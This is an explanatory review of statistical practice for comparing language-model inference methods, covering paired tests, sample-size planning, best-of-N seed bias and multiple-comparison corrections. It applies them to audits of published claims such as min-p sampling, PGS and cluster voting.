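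For two methods tested on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian calculation tries many combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it explains the observed results. It was the only approach that used paired data and had accurate coverage on small tests. The simulations favour it somewhat, because they drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on a normal approximation.

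Only the problems on which two methods disagree show which one is better, so a paired comparison can have too little data even when the test set is large. Suppose that on 30 problems, method A alone succeeds on five and method B alone on none. The gap is 16.7 points with a standard error of 6.8, so z is 2.45 and the p-value is about 0.014. But the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the chance that five fair coins all land the same way. It would give the same p-value for 500 problems with the same five disagreements. The tests agree with each other when there is more data. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts, the false-positive rates of five paired tests were all within about one percentage point of 5%.

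*Don't Pass@k*, a 2026 paper on very small mathematics tests, also recommends Bayesian intervals and treats a gap as meaningful when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than a significance test at the 5% level. When both models have the same standard error, the rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas an unpaired test requires 2.8 and a paired test usually requires less.

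 The rule has practical advantages even so: *Don’t Pass@𝑘* reports more stable rankings from fewer samples than pass@k gave.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For significance at the 5% level, D must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. On a normal curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

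Δ = 2.80 × √( [P + (G(A) + G(B) − 2C) / K] / n )

The expression under the root is the variance of D from the central equation. Solving for the number of prompts gives

n = 7.84 × [P + (G(A) + G(B) − 2C) / K] / Δ²

Miller derives the same formula without the covariance C. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of prompts.

Suppose the gap is two points, P = 0.02, each method has a generation variance of 0.10, and the draws are independent. With one repeat, the bracketed term is 0.22 and n is 7.84 × 0.22 / 0.0004 = 4,312. With ten repeats, the bracketed term falls to 0.04 and n to 784. The total number of generations counts one answer per method, prompt and repeat.

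| Repeats | Prompts | Total generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,312 | 8,624 |
| 2 | 2,352 | 9,408 |
| 3 | 1,699 | 10,194 |
| 5 | 1,176 | 11,760 |
| 10 | 784 | 15,680 |

Ten repeats reduce the number of prompts by 82% but require 82% more generations, so one repeat is the cheapest design if prompts are free. If each new prompt has a cost, the total is n × (cost of a prompt + K × cost of running both methods once), and the cheapest number of repeats is approximately

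K = √( [(G(A) + G(B) − 2C) / P] × [cost of a prompt / cost of running both methods once] )

In this example, a second repeat is worthwhile once a new prompt costs more than a fifth as much as running both methods once. When the two costs are equal, one repeat and ten repeats have the same total cost, and three repeats cost 21% less. Ten repeats are best when a prompt costs ten times as much as running both methods once.

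The number of prompts is often fixed. With 500 prompts, detecting the two-point gap would take 37 repeats. With fewer than 392 prompts, no number of repeats would be enough, because prompt noise alone is too large.

If shared random draws raised C to 0.05, a comparison with one repeat would need 2,352 prompts instead of 4,312. Comparing two selection rules that choose from a shared pool and differ in correctness on 10% of prompts would need about 1,950 prompts.

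In his planning example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, but he makes an arithmetic error. Two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 give a P of 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions are enough.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala applies the sample-size formula to published rankings. The resolution ratio is q = N/N*, where N is the number of prompts in the test and N* is the number that would give 80% power for a gap as large as the observed one. A ratio of at least 1 means that the test is large enough. For a single pair it is another way of writing z:

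q = z² / 7.84

A two-point gap with a standard error of two points has a z of 1 and a q of 0.13. If the test used 500 prompts, it would need about 3,900 prompts instead.

Kotawala calculated q for 40 comparisons among five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Eleven comparisons had a ratio below 1, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. Every gap above five points had a ratio above 1. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours had a ratio below 1, and clustering by subject raised that to six.

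Two models can differ significantly even when the ratio is below 1. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 and a q of about one half. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a test with that many questions would detect it only about half the time. The observed gap is also a noisy estimate of the true one, and as the observed gap approaches zero, N* grows without limit. An experimenter planning a new test should instead use the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

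Kotawala also found that an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's planning formula is paired.

Tests with low power exaggerate the differences they detect. With a true gap of two points, 500 prompts and the variances above, one repeat gives a standard error of 2.1 points and about 16% power. An observed gap in the right direction must then reach 4.1 points to be significant, about twice the true gap. If papers report only significant gaps, their readers will see mostly inflated ones.

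### Stopping early and dropping weak candidates

Running every candidate on every prompt wastes compute on those that are clearly worse. Successive halving reduces this waste by dropping the worse half of the candidates after each round. With eight settings of a method and 500 prompts, for example, a researcher can run all eight on the first 125 prompts, the best four on the next 125 and the best two on the last 250. This takes 2,000 runs instead of 4,000, and the last two settings are still run on every prompt.

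Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, add pairing to Successive Rejects, a related algorithm that drops the weakest candidate after each round. Their version gives all remaining models the same prompts, so difficulty common to all the models cancels out when it compares them. They prove that its guarantees improve as the models become more similar, so it should suit comparisons of inference-time methods that run on the same model. They report the lowest average error rate among the algorithms tested on 15 benchmarks, and say the approach can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

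Other algorithms save more by predicting scores they haven't measured. Zhou et al. (2025), in *On Speeding up Language Model Evaluation*, filled in missing results from patterns in the known ones and found the best method with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) also accounts for the cost of each run, which would matter when comparing best-of-64 with a single answer.

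These algorithms are designed to find a winner, not to measure its lead. The eliminated candidates have few results, and the winner survived the early rounds partly by luck. Separating nearly tied candidates still takes many evaluations, but the difference between them may not matter to someone choosing a method. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces one solution to Bechhofer in 1954, who required only that the chosen option be within a set margin of the best with a set probability.

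A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false positive rate only if it is run once. Testing after each fifth of the prompts and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to about 14%.

An e-process lets the researcher check the results any number of times. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the assumption that the methods are equal. If they are equal, the bets are fair or worse, and the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can stop and declare a difference as soon as it reaches 20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) combines this test with actively choosing prompts that are likely to separate the models. This flexibility in when to stop requires more prompts. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro analysis, the version valid at every sample size needed 2.15 times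 as many as a test with a fixed sample size.

### The best of ten equal runs

Reporting the highest of several results introduces a bias that ordinary error bars ignore. Suppose m runs have the same expected score and their random errors are independent and normal. The highest is below a value x only if all m are, which has probability Φ(x)^m, where Φ(x) is the probability that one run is below x. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean:

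E[max] = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density. For ten runs, the formula gives 1.54 standard deviations, which the table converts to percentage points for two tests. The first has 500 prompts and a generation variance of 0.10, so one run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The second is AIME'24, where Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points for R1-Distill.

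| Equal runs | Expected best, in standard deviations | 500 prompts | AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 points | 12.0 points |

A researcher who reports the best of ten seeds on 500 prompts can expect a two-point improvement even if the method is no better than its rival. Averaging the ten seeds avoids this bias without extra runs and reduces the standard deviation from 1.4 points to 0.45.

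The same thing happens when a researcher tries ten temperatures or reward weights and reports the best. Some of the improvement may be real, since some settings are better than others, but the highest score still overstates the chosen setting's expected score. If a researcher tries 20 settings for one method and two for the other, and the settings have no effect, the first method has an expected advantage of 1.8 points on the 500 prompts. Unequal tuning is one of the issues in the dispute over min-p sampling.

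Trying the same number of settings for both methods cancels the bias that picking the best score adds to their difference, provided their scores are equally noisy. If one method has a standard deviation of two points and the other one point, trying ten settings each still gives the noisier method an advantage of 1.5 points. Equal numbers can also be unfair to a method with more parameters, since ten trials cover one temperature scale well but not a combination of temperature, truncation and reward weight. A curve of the expected best score against the number of trials, like those Dodge and colleagues studied, lets readers compare methods at any equal budget.

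### Several comparisons at once

Testing ten methods that are no better than a baseline, each at the 5% level, gives at least one false positive 40% of the time if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests share prompts or a baseline.

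The stricter level requires more data. For ten tests, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the two-point comparison with one repeat needs about 7,300 prompts instead of 4,312. In Kotawala's leaderboard data, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few prompts before correcting for all 40, and 14 did afterward.

Holm's method offers the same protection and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, declaring results significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × position/m, and declares that result and all those before it significant. The next table applies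 the three methods to five p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which of many decoding settings deserve further study. Holm is better for a paper's main claim, where one false positive would be serious.

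A claim that a method wins in every setting needs a different test. To claim that A beats B at each of five temperatures, we need A to be significantly better at every one. The five tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because we would accept a false claim only if we got a false positive at a temperature where A is not better. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and its p-value is the largest of the five.

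Such a claim is hard to establish. Even if A is better at every temperature, five independent tests with 80% power each will all come out significant only 33% of the time. Raising the overall power to 80% takes about 70% more prompts. Counting wins is not enough, because A can come out ahead at all five temperatures by margins well within the noise, and errors in results on the same prompts tend to be correlated. If the claim concerns average performance, the researcher can average each prompt's differences over the five temperatures and run one test.

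None of these corrections adjusts the estimated size of a gap. A gap that survives Bonferroni may well be real, but if the researcher picked it as the largest of ten, its estimated size is probably still too large.

### Fresh data for the final comparison

Measuring the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it corrects its inflated score. If the researcher only picked the best seed, new random draws on the same prompts are enough. Tuning requires new prompts, because the winning setting may happen to suit the original ones. That advantage is part of the prompt variance P, so new draws on the same prompts don't remove it.

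Official guidance gives the same advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. The network links government bodies in nine countries and the EU. Its guidance builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It recommends dividing the prompts into three separate sets, with two to five prompts for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It also recommends recording every setting tried, including discarded ones, so that readers can judge how much selection lies behind a result.

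The proposed split leaves little data for the comparison. With the variances used above and one repeat, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 5.9 points on 500 prompts, but 11.7 points on the 125 left after a typical split. Ten repeats on those 125 prompts lower it to 5.0 points, so repeats are especially useful after a split. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A method whose only setting is temperature may need far fewer tuning prompts than one with many settings, which leaves more for the final test.

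The evaluation set counts as held-out data for only one decision. If a researcher sees the final result, changes the reward weight and runs the evaluation again, those prompts have become tuning data, and the better of the two scores has the same upward bias as the best of two seeds.

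## Which reported gains exceed the noise

Some reported gains are too small to distinguish from noise. Others are too large to be noise but come from something other than the credited method, such as a more thorough search for good settings. Checking for noise requires a standard error, while identifying the cause requires a control experiment that removes only the ingredient in question.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested reasoning models over ten seeds and found that several gains from training were noise. Among inference-time methods, researchers have re-examined min-p sampling in the most detail.

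### The original evidence for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of generated text. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Their evidence included tests of Mistral 7B on GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

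| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09 | 35.18 | 29.02 | 29.18 |
| 1.0 | 27.67 | 30.86 | 25.00 | 25.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 18.42 | 24.78 | 28.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 6.21 | 6.47 | 26.34 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 24.55 |

On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the p(1 − p) rule gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between min-p and top-p at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. Top-p's lead at 0.7 is within the noise, and min-p's 3.2-point lead at 1.0 is about 2.5 standard errors. Min-p's 17.7-point lead at 1.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

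GPQA has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, not the 1 to 1.5 that Nguyen and colleagues give for both tests. Random guessing would score about 25%. At a temperature of 3, min-p probably keeps the model producing valid answers while top-p does not, but min-p's answers are no better than guesses.

Noise therefore can't explain min-p's advantage at high temperatures. But on GSM8K, both methods did best at a temperature of 0.7, where they were about equal, so someone who only wants correct answers would use that temperature and gain nothing from min-p.

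### Twelve tests on the human ratings

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined all the evidence for min-p. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the work began after a Stanford doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student had come to feel that all samplers were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

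In the original human study, participants rated the quality and diversity of text from three samplers: min-p, top-p and basic sampling, which uses temperature alone. The study covered temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a "high" and a "low" diversity setting. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p in all settings, and supported this with a single paired test on the pooled ratings. They left out the ratings of basic sampling, which made up a third of the data.

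Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran a separate one-sided paired test for each measure, temperature and rival sampler, using only the high-diversity setting. The table gives the p-values, based on 53 participants.

| Claim tested | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality than basic | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Higher quality than top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
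| More diverse than basic | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| More diverse than top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 results are significant at the 5% level without correction. Only one, the quality advantage over basic sampling at temperature 3, remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042. Holm's method also leaves one significant result, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves two. The intersection–union test of superiority in every setting has a p-value of 0.378.

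Schaeffer and colleagues analyse only the high-diversity setting, which halves the data, but they give good reasons for doing so. Min-p is claimed to improve quality and diversity together, and its developers had publicly called the low-diversity setting "quite experimental". In that setting top-p used p = 0.1, which usually leaves very few tokens to choose from and lowered its scores. The pooled test included those scores, so it partly measured the effect of a poor choice of p for top-p.

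The 12 tests hint at a modest advantage for min-p and don't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and five of the differences were significant. If min-p had no advantage, the expected number would be at most 0.6. The comparisons share participants and texts, so they are not independent.

The tests also had limited power. With 53 participants, a single test at the corrected threshold reaches 80% power only if the true advantage is at least about 0.48 standard deviations of the participants' rating differences. Even the weak result for quality against basic sampling at temperature 1 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.32 standard deviations. To support equality, a study would need an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

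Adding participants may not be enough to narrow the uncertainty. The first study's sampled text was three short paragraphs. If all participants read the same paragraphs, an unusually good sample would raise everyone's ratings, and the paired tests would not count this effect as noise. Averaging it out would require new samples from each method.

Participants also described which sampler they preferred. Nguyen and colleagues reported that these comments favoured min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues classified the same comments and found that more participants preferred basic sampling than preferred min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

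### Giving every sampler the same tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a sweep on GSM8K to test whether min-p helps once every sampler has good settings. The sweep covered nine models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They tested each model at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k (which keeps the k most probable tokens), top-p and min-p, and ran every combination with three seeds. The sweep and a later rerun took about 6,000 hours on A100 processors.

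The analysis had three steps:

1. Average each combination's score over the three seeds.
2. Draw the same number of combinations at random for each sampler, from 1 to 100, and record each sampler's highest score.
3. Repeat the draw 150 times and average the results.

When each sampler was given the same number of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. The sweep was precise enough to show a consistent advantage of several points, because under Wang's model of question difficulty, a score of 50% averaged over three seeds has a generation error of about 0.6 points.

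A second analysis compared min-p's best score with the best score of any other sampler, and min-p matched or trailed it. This is slightly unfair to min-p, because the other samplers together have up to three times as many settings. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 30 scores would be about half a standard deviation above the best of 10. The first analysis doesn't have this problem.

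Unequal tuning may also have affected the original results on creative writing, where a language model compared each sampler's text with text from basic sampling at temperature 1. Min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as basic sampling. The reported win rates were 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p, a gap of 1.94 points, but the first was the higher of min-p's two scores and the second was the lower of top-p's two. Using the higher score for both reduces the gap to 1.58 points, and using the lower score for both reduces it to 0.07.

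Nguyen and colleagues originally gave no uncertainty for these win rates. They used the AlpacaEval benchmark, and even on all 805 of its prompts, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so neither sampler's score is clearly different from 50%.

### How the min-p authors replied

Nguyen and colleagues accepted some of the criticisms and answered others with new evidence. They confirmed that they had left out the ratings of basic sampling, and they added those ratings to a table in the final paper. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, explaining that the figure came from a text search for its name, which returns many false matches.

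The main response to the criticism of the human ratings was a second study with new participants, a new scoring guide, one complete story instead of three paragraphs, and more reasonable values of p for top-p. The second study also applied temperature before truncation, while the first applied it afterwards, so the two studies tested different versions of min-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new data as further evidence against min-p. Min-p did better than the other methods in some conditions, such as the high-diversity setting at temperature 2, but its ratings there were lower than at temperature 1. They also found that one of min-p's reported averages, 7.80, should have been 5.80.

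The min-p authors objected that the GSM8K sweep used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied the command from the authors' public notebook, but they repeated the sweep with the standard format. The results were nearly identical, except that min-p now scored higher on two of 12 models.

The revised min-p paper also defends comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. This is reasonable for someone who needs a high temperature to get varied text, and the large gaps in the table above are relevant to that person, but it doesn't support a general claim of superiority. GSM8K and GPQA score only correctness, so they can't show whether the extra variety is worth the lost accuracy. The revised paper examines that trade-off separately.

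The two sides disagree more about which comparison matters than about the data. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p can sometimes help at high temperatures, where overall performance is worse. They suspect that all samplers perform about equally after equal tuning, but say this needs more research.

### A 31.8-point gain from shorter answers

An effect can be many times larger than its standard error and still be attributed to the wrong cause. In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) audited Perturbation-Grounded Selection (PGS), a selection rule for models that answer questions about images. PGS is based on the plausible idea that if an answer really comes from the image, the model should give it again after a slight crop, rotation or change of brightness.

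The model first writes eight long answers with step-by-step reasoning. It then writes four short answers, without reasoning, for each of six altered versions of the image. The score of a candidate answer c is

score(c) = long answers that give c + λ × Σ over altered images (share of short answers that give c)

Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary majority vote over the eight long answers. The main experiments use λ = 2.

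On TextVQA, which asks about text visible in photographs, PGS raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 54.4% to 86.2%, averaged over three seeds on 300 questions. Those two accuracies limit how often the methods can disagree, so the standard error of the gain can't exceed about 4.1 points. The 31.8-point gain is therefore at least about 7.8 standard errors.

But PGS differs from the majority vote by adding both short answers and altered images. To separate the two, Zheng and Kurban used a format-matched control, in which they added 24 short answers about the original image to the same eight long answers and took a majority vote over all 32.

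| Test | Majority vote of eight long answers | PGS | Format-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

The control reproduced the whole gain on TextVQA without altering any image. The Qwen model answers these questions better when it doesn't reason at length first. The effect was smaller for LLaVA-OneVision, where the same short answers raised TextVQA accuracy by 2.5 points, from 78.8% to 81.3%. On the other three tests, PGS changed the Qwen model's accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

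The control doesn't match PGS exactly at λ = 2, where each short answer counts as half a vote in PGS but a full vote in the control. The weights are equal at λ = 4, which Zheng and Kurban also tested. PGS scored 89.0% on TextVQA at that setting, 1.4 points above the control, but 52.0% on ViLP, 1.7 points below it. The two were almost level on MMMU. The fairer weighting therefore doesn't show a consistent benefit from altering the images.

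The 95% interval for PGS minus the control at λ = 2 is −3.4 to +0.8 points on TextVQA. On ViLP it is −2.2 to −0.6, so PGS looks slightly harmful there, although Zheng and Kurban write that all such intervals overlap zero. The intervals pool three seeds, and they could be too narrow by a factor of up to √3 if the bootstrap resampled each seed's result separately instead of resampling whole questions. Widened by that full factor, the ViLP interval would reach almost to zero.

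Replacing the altered images with blank ones reduced PGS's TextVQA accuracy from 87.7% to 7.9% in an earlier run, so PGS depends on the image. But this doesn't show that it selects better answers than a simple vote.

### Voting on mathematics and on open-ended text

Semantic cluster voting groups answers by meaning and returns the most central answer in the largest group. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested it in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, it groups only the final answers and returns the most common one in the largest group.

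On 200 problems from MATH-500, voting over 32 samples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 59.0% with a single answer to 67.5%. The gain of 8.5 points has a 95% interval of 4.0 to 13.0, which implies a paired standard error of about 2.3 points. An estimate from these figures is that the methods differed in correctness on about 23 problems, with voting right on 20 and the single answer right on three. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for that split.

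The gain is too large to be chance, but it doesn't come from the clustering. On a separate set of 50 problems, cluster voting and plain majority voting both scored 74%. Cluster voting also beat a single answer in all three model families on this smaller set, by 10 to 29 points averaged over two seeds. Those gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best voting score across six sample sizes, while the single answer has only one score.

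Much of the noise comes from the baseline, which is the first sample in the pool. On the 50 problems, Qwen's baseline accuracy was 64% with one seed and 54% with the other, while cluster voting's best score was 74% with both. The measured gain therefore doubled from 10 to 20 points. Averaging the accuracy of all 64 samples in each pool would have given a much steadier baseline without generating any more samples.

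Voting added little on open-ended prompts, where a language model graded answers from 1 to 10. The largest gain for any of the three models, averaged over the two seeds, was 0.30 points. In the detailed results for Qwen, the gain with 64 samples was 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.44. With fewer samples, every interval included zero. The 64-sample gain may be real, but its p-value of about 0.016 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five sample sizes tested.

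The likely reason is that the samples were too similar, and a selection rule can't gain much when every candidate is about equally good. In a typical set of eight answers to an open-ended prompt, 97% fell into one group. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model began all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the answers more varied but reduced the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 points of that, and the interval for this gain included zero.

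### Better candidates that selection misses

In other tasks the candidates do differ in quality, but the selection rule can't identify the good ones. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the point to click. It compared the greedy prediction with eight random samples, using four models and 500 items from each of five benchmarks.

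Choosing a correct click whenever the eight samples included one would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points, depending on the model. Choosing the medoid, the sampled point with the smallest total distance to the others, changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

They give no intervals, but we can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the size of the test. If the medoid and the greedy prediction differed in correctness on 10% of a model's 2,500 items, the standard error would be 0.6 points. A gain of more than about 1.5 points would then be unlikely for any of the four models. This is stronger evidence of no useful gain than the non-significant min-p ratings, because the uncertainty is small compared with the 5 to 11 points that could be gained.

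The medoid fails because it tends to lie in the largest cluster of points, and on many items that the greedy prediction missed, only one or two of the eight samples were correct. Reaching the full available gain would also require a perfect checker that recognises even a lucky click, so a practical scorer would capture only part of it.

### Gains over best-of-N in alignment papers

*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) proposes a variant of soft best-of-N, which is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each candidate's scaled score r/λ and returning the candidate with the highest total. ExpBoN uses exponential noise instead. The paper proves that, for any given set of candidates, the expected score of ExpBoN's choice is at least as high as soft best-of-N's at the same λ. This result needs no significance test, but it concerns the scorer's score, which can differ from true quality.

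ExpGSI is a version of guided speculative inference (GSI), in which a small model drafts reasoning steps and a large model helps choose among them. ExpGSI replaces GSI's soft best-of-N step and can stop checking candidates early. The tests used 400 problems from MATH500, 400 from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and 272 from Minerva Math, with three seeds for one pair of models and two for the other.

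The published error figures describe variation between seeds and leave out prompt noise, so the standard errors that follow are estimates from the test sizes. With accuracies near 60%, the p(1 − p) rule gives a standard error for a difference in the three-test average, with one seed, of

√[(0.24/400 + 0.24/400 + 0.24/272) / 9] = 1.5 points

If generation noise makes up four fifths of the variance, as Wang found on MATH500, this falls to 1.2 points with two seeds and 1.0 with three. The table gives ExpGSI's accuracy minus each alternative's, in percentage points.

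| Models and candidates per step | Soft best-of-N, small model | Ordinary GSI | Soft best-of-N, large model | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 4 | +4.0 | 0.0 | −2.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 16 | +1.6 | −0.4 | −2.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 | +5.9 | −0.8 | −5.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 16 | +7.0 | +0.8 | −4.1 | 1.2 |

Three of ExpGSI's four gains over soft best-of-N with the small model exceed two standard errors. But ordinary GSI has nearly the same gains, so they come from involving the large model, not from the exponential noise. When the large model generates all the candidates, soft best-of-N is more accurate than ExpGSI in every row.

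Liu, Wan and Gündüz mainly claim that ExpGSI matches GSI's accuracy with less computation. The reduction in computation is clearly larger than the noise. For Qwen2.5-Math with 16 candidates, the estimated computation per problem fell by 39%, from 1,627 to 999 trillion operations, and the variation between seeds was only about 24 trillion. The claim of equal accuracy is less certain. In the same setting, the estimated interval for the accuracy difference runs from about −2.4 to +1.6 points, so a loss of two points remains possible.

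Other papers report fewer numbers to calculate with. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which selects more cautiously when a prompt's scores suggest that the highest ones may be misleading. They plot their main results as curves and average ten trials, each drawn from the same pool of 4,096 answers per prompt. This averages out the variation from which answers each trial drew, but not the variation from the choice of prompts. If Best-of-Tails and best-of-N differed in correctness on 10% of GSM8K's problems, the accuracy gap between them would have to reach about 1.7 points to be significant in one run.

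Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, report 70% fewer false acceptances than best-of-N in a test on film-review sentiment. A false acceptance is a returned answer that falls below an acceptable standard. Their system can decline to answer, whereas standard best-of-N always returns something, so a matched control would let best-of-N decline equally often. The number of failures also matters, because a two-sided McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements. A 70% reduction therefore means little unless best-of-N had at least nine failures.

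The comparison of ARGS, a reward-guided decoding method, with ordinary decoding used 300 prompts. With that many prompts, the win rate has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so if ties count as half a win, it should exceed about 55.7% to count as evidence that ARGS gives better answers.

### Gains, controls and verdicts

The table collects the main results. Intervals marked "est." are rough estimates from test sizes, and the others come from the papers.

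| Reported gain | Control or correction | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p, higher human ratings in all settings | Bonferroni correction leaves 1 of 12 tests significant | Not reported for the differences | Not established, but equality not shown either |
| Min-p over top-p on GSM8K at temperature 1.5, +17.7 points | Equal tuning of all samplers removes the advantage on most models | 15.5 to 19.9 (est.) | Real at that temperature, no general advantage |
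| PGS on TextVQA, +31.8 points | Format-matched control scores 1.3 points higher than PGS | −3.4 to +0.8 for PGS minus control | Real, but due to short answers |
| Cluster voting on MATH-500, +8.5 points | Plain majority voting does equally well on 50 problems | 4.0 to 13.0 | Gain from voting survives, clustering adds nothing |
| Cluster voting on open-ended text, +0.24 judge points | Correction for five sample sizes removes significance | 0.05 to 0.44 | Small and uncertain |
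| Medoid selection of clicks, −1.4 to +0.3 points | Perfect checker would gain 5.1 to 11.0 points | About ±1.2 around each figure (est.) | No useful gain |
| ExpGSI over soft best-of-N with the small model, +1.6 to +7.0 points | Ordinary GSI is within 0.8 points of ExpGSI | About ±2.0 to ±2.3 around each figure (est.) | Mostly real, but due to the large model |
| ExpGSI, 39% less computation than GSI | Same models, problems and number of candidates | Far narrower than the saving (est.) | Survives |
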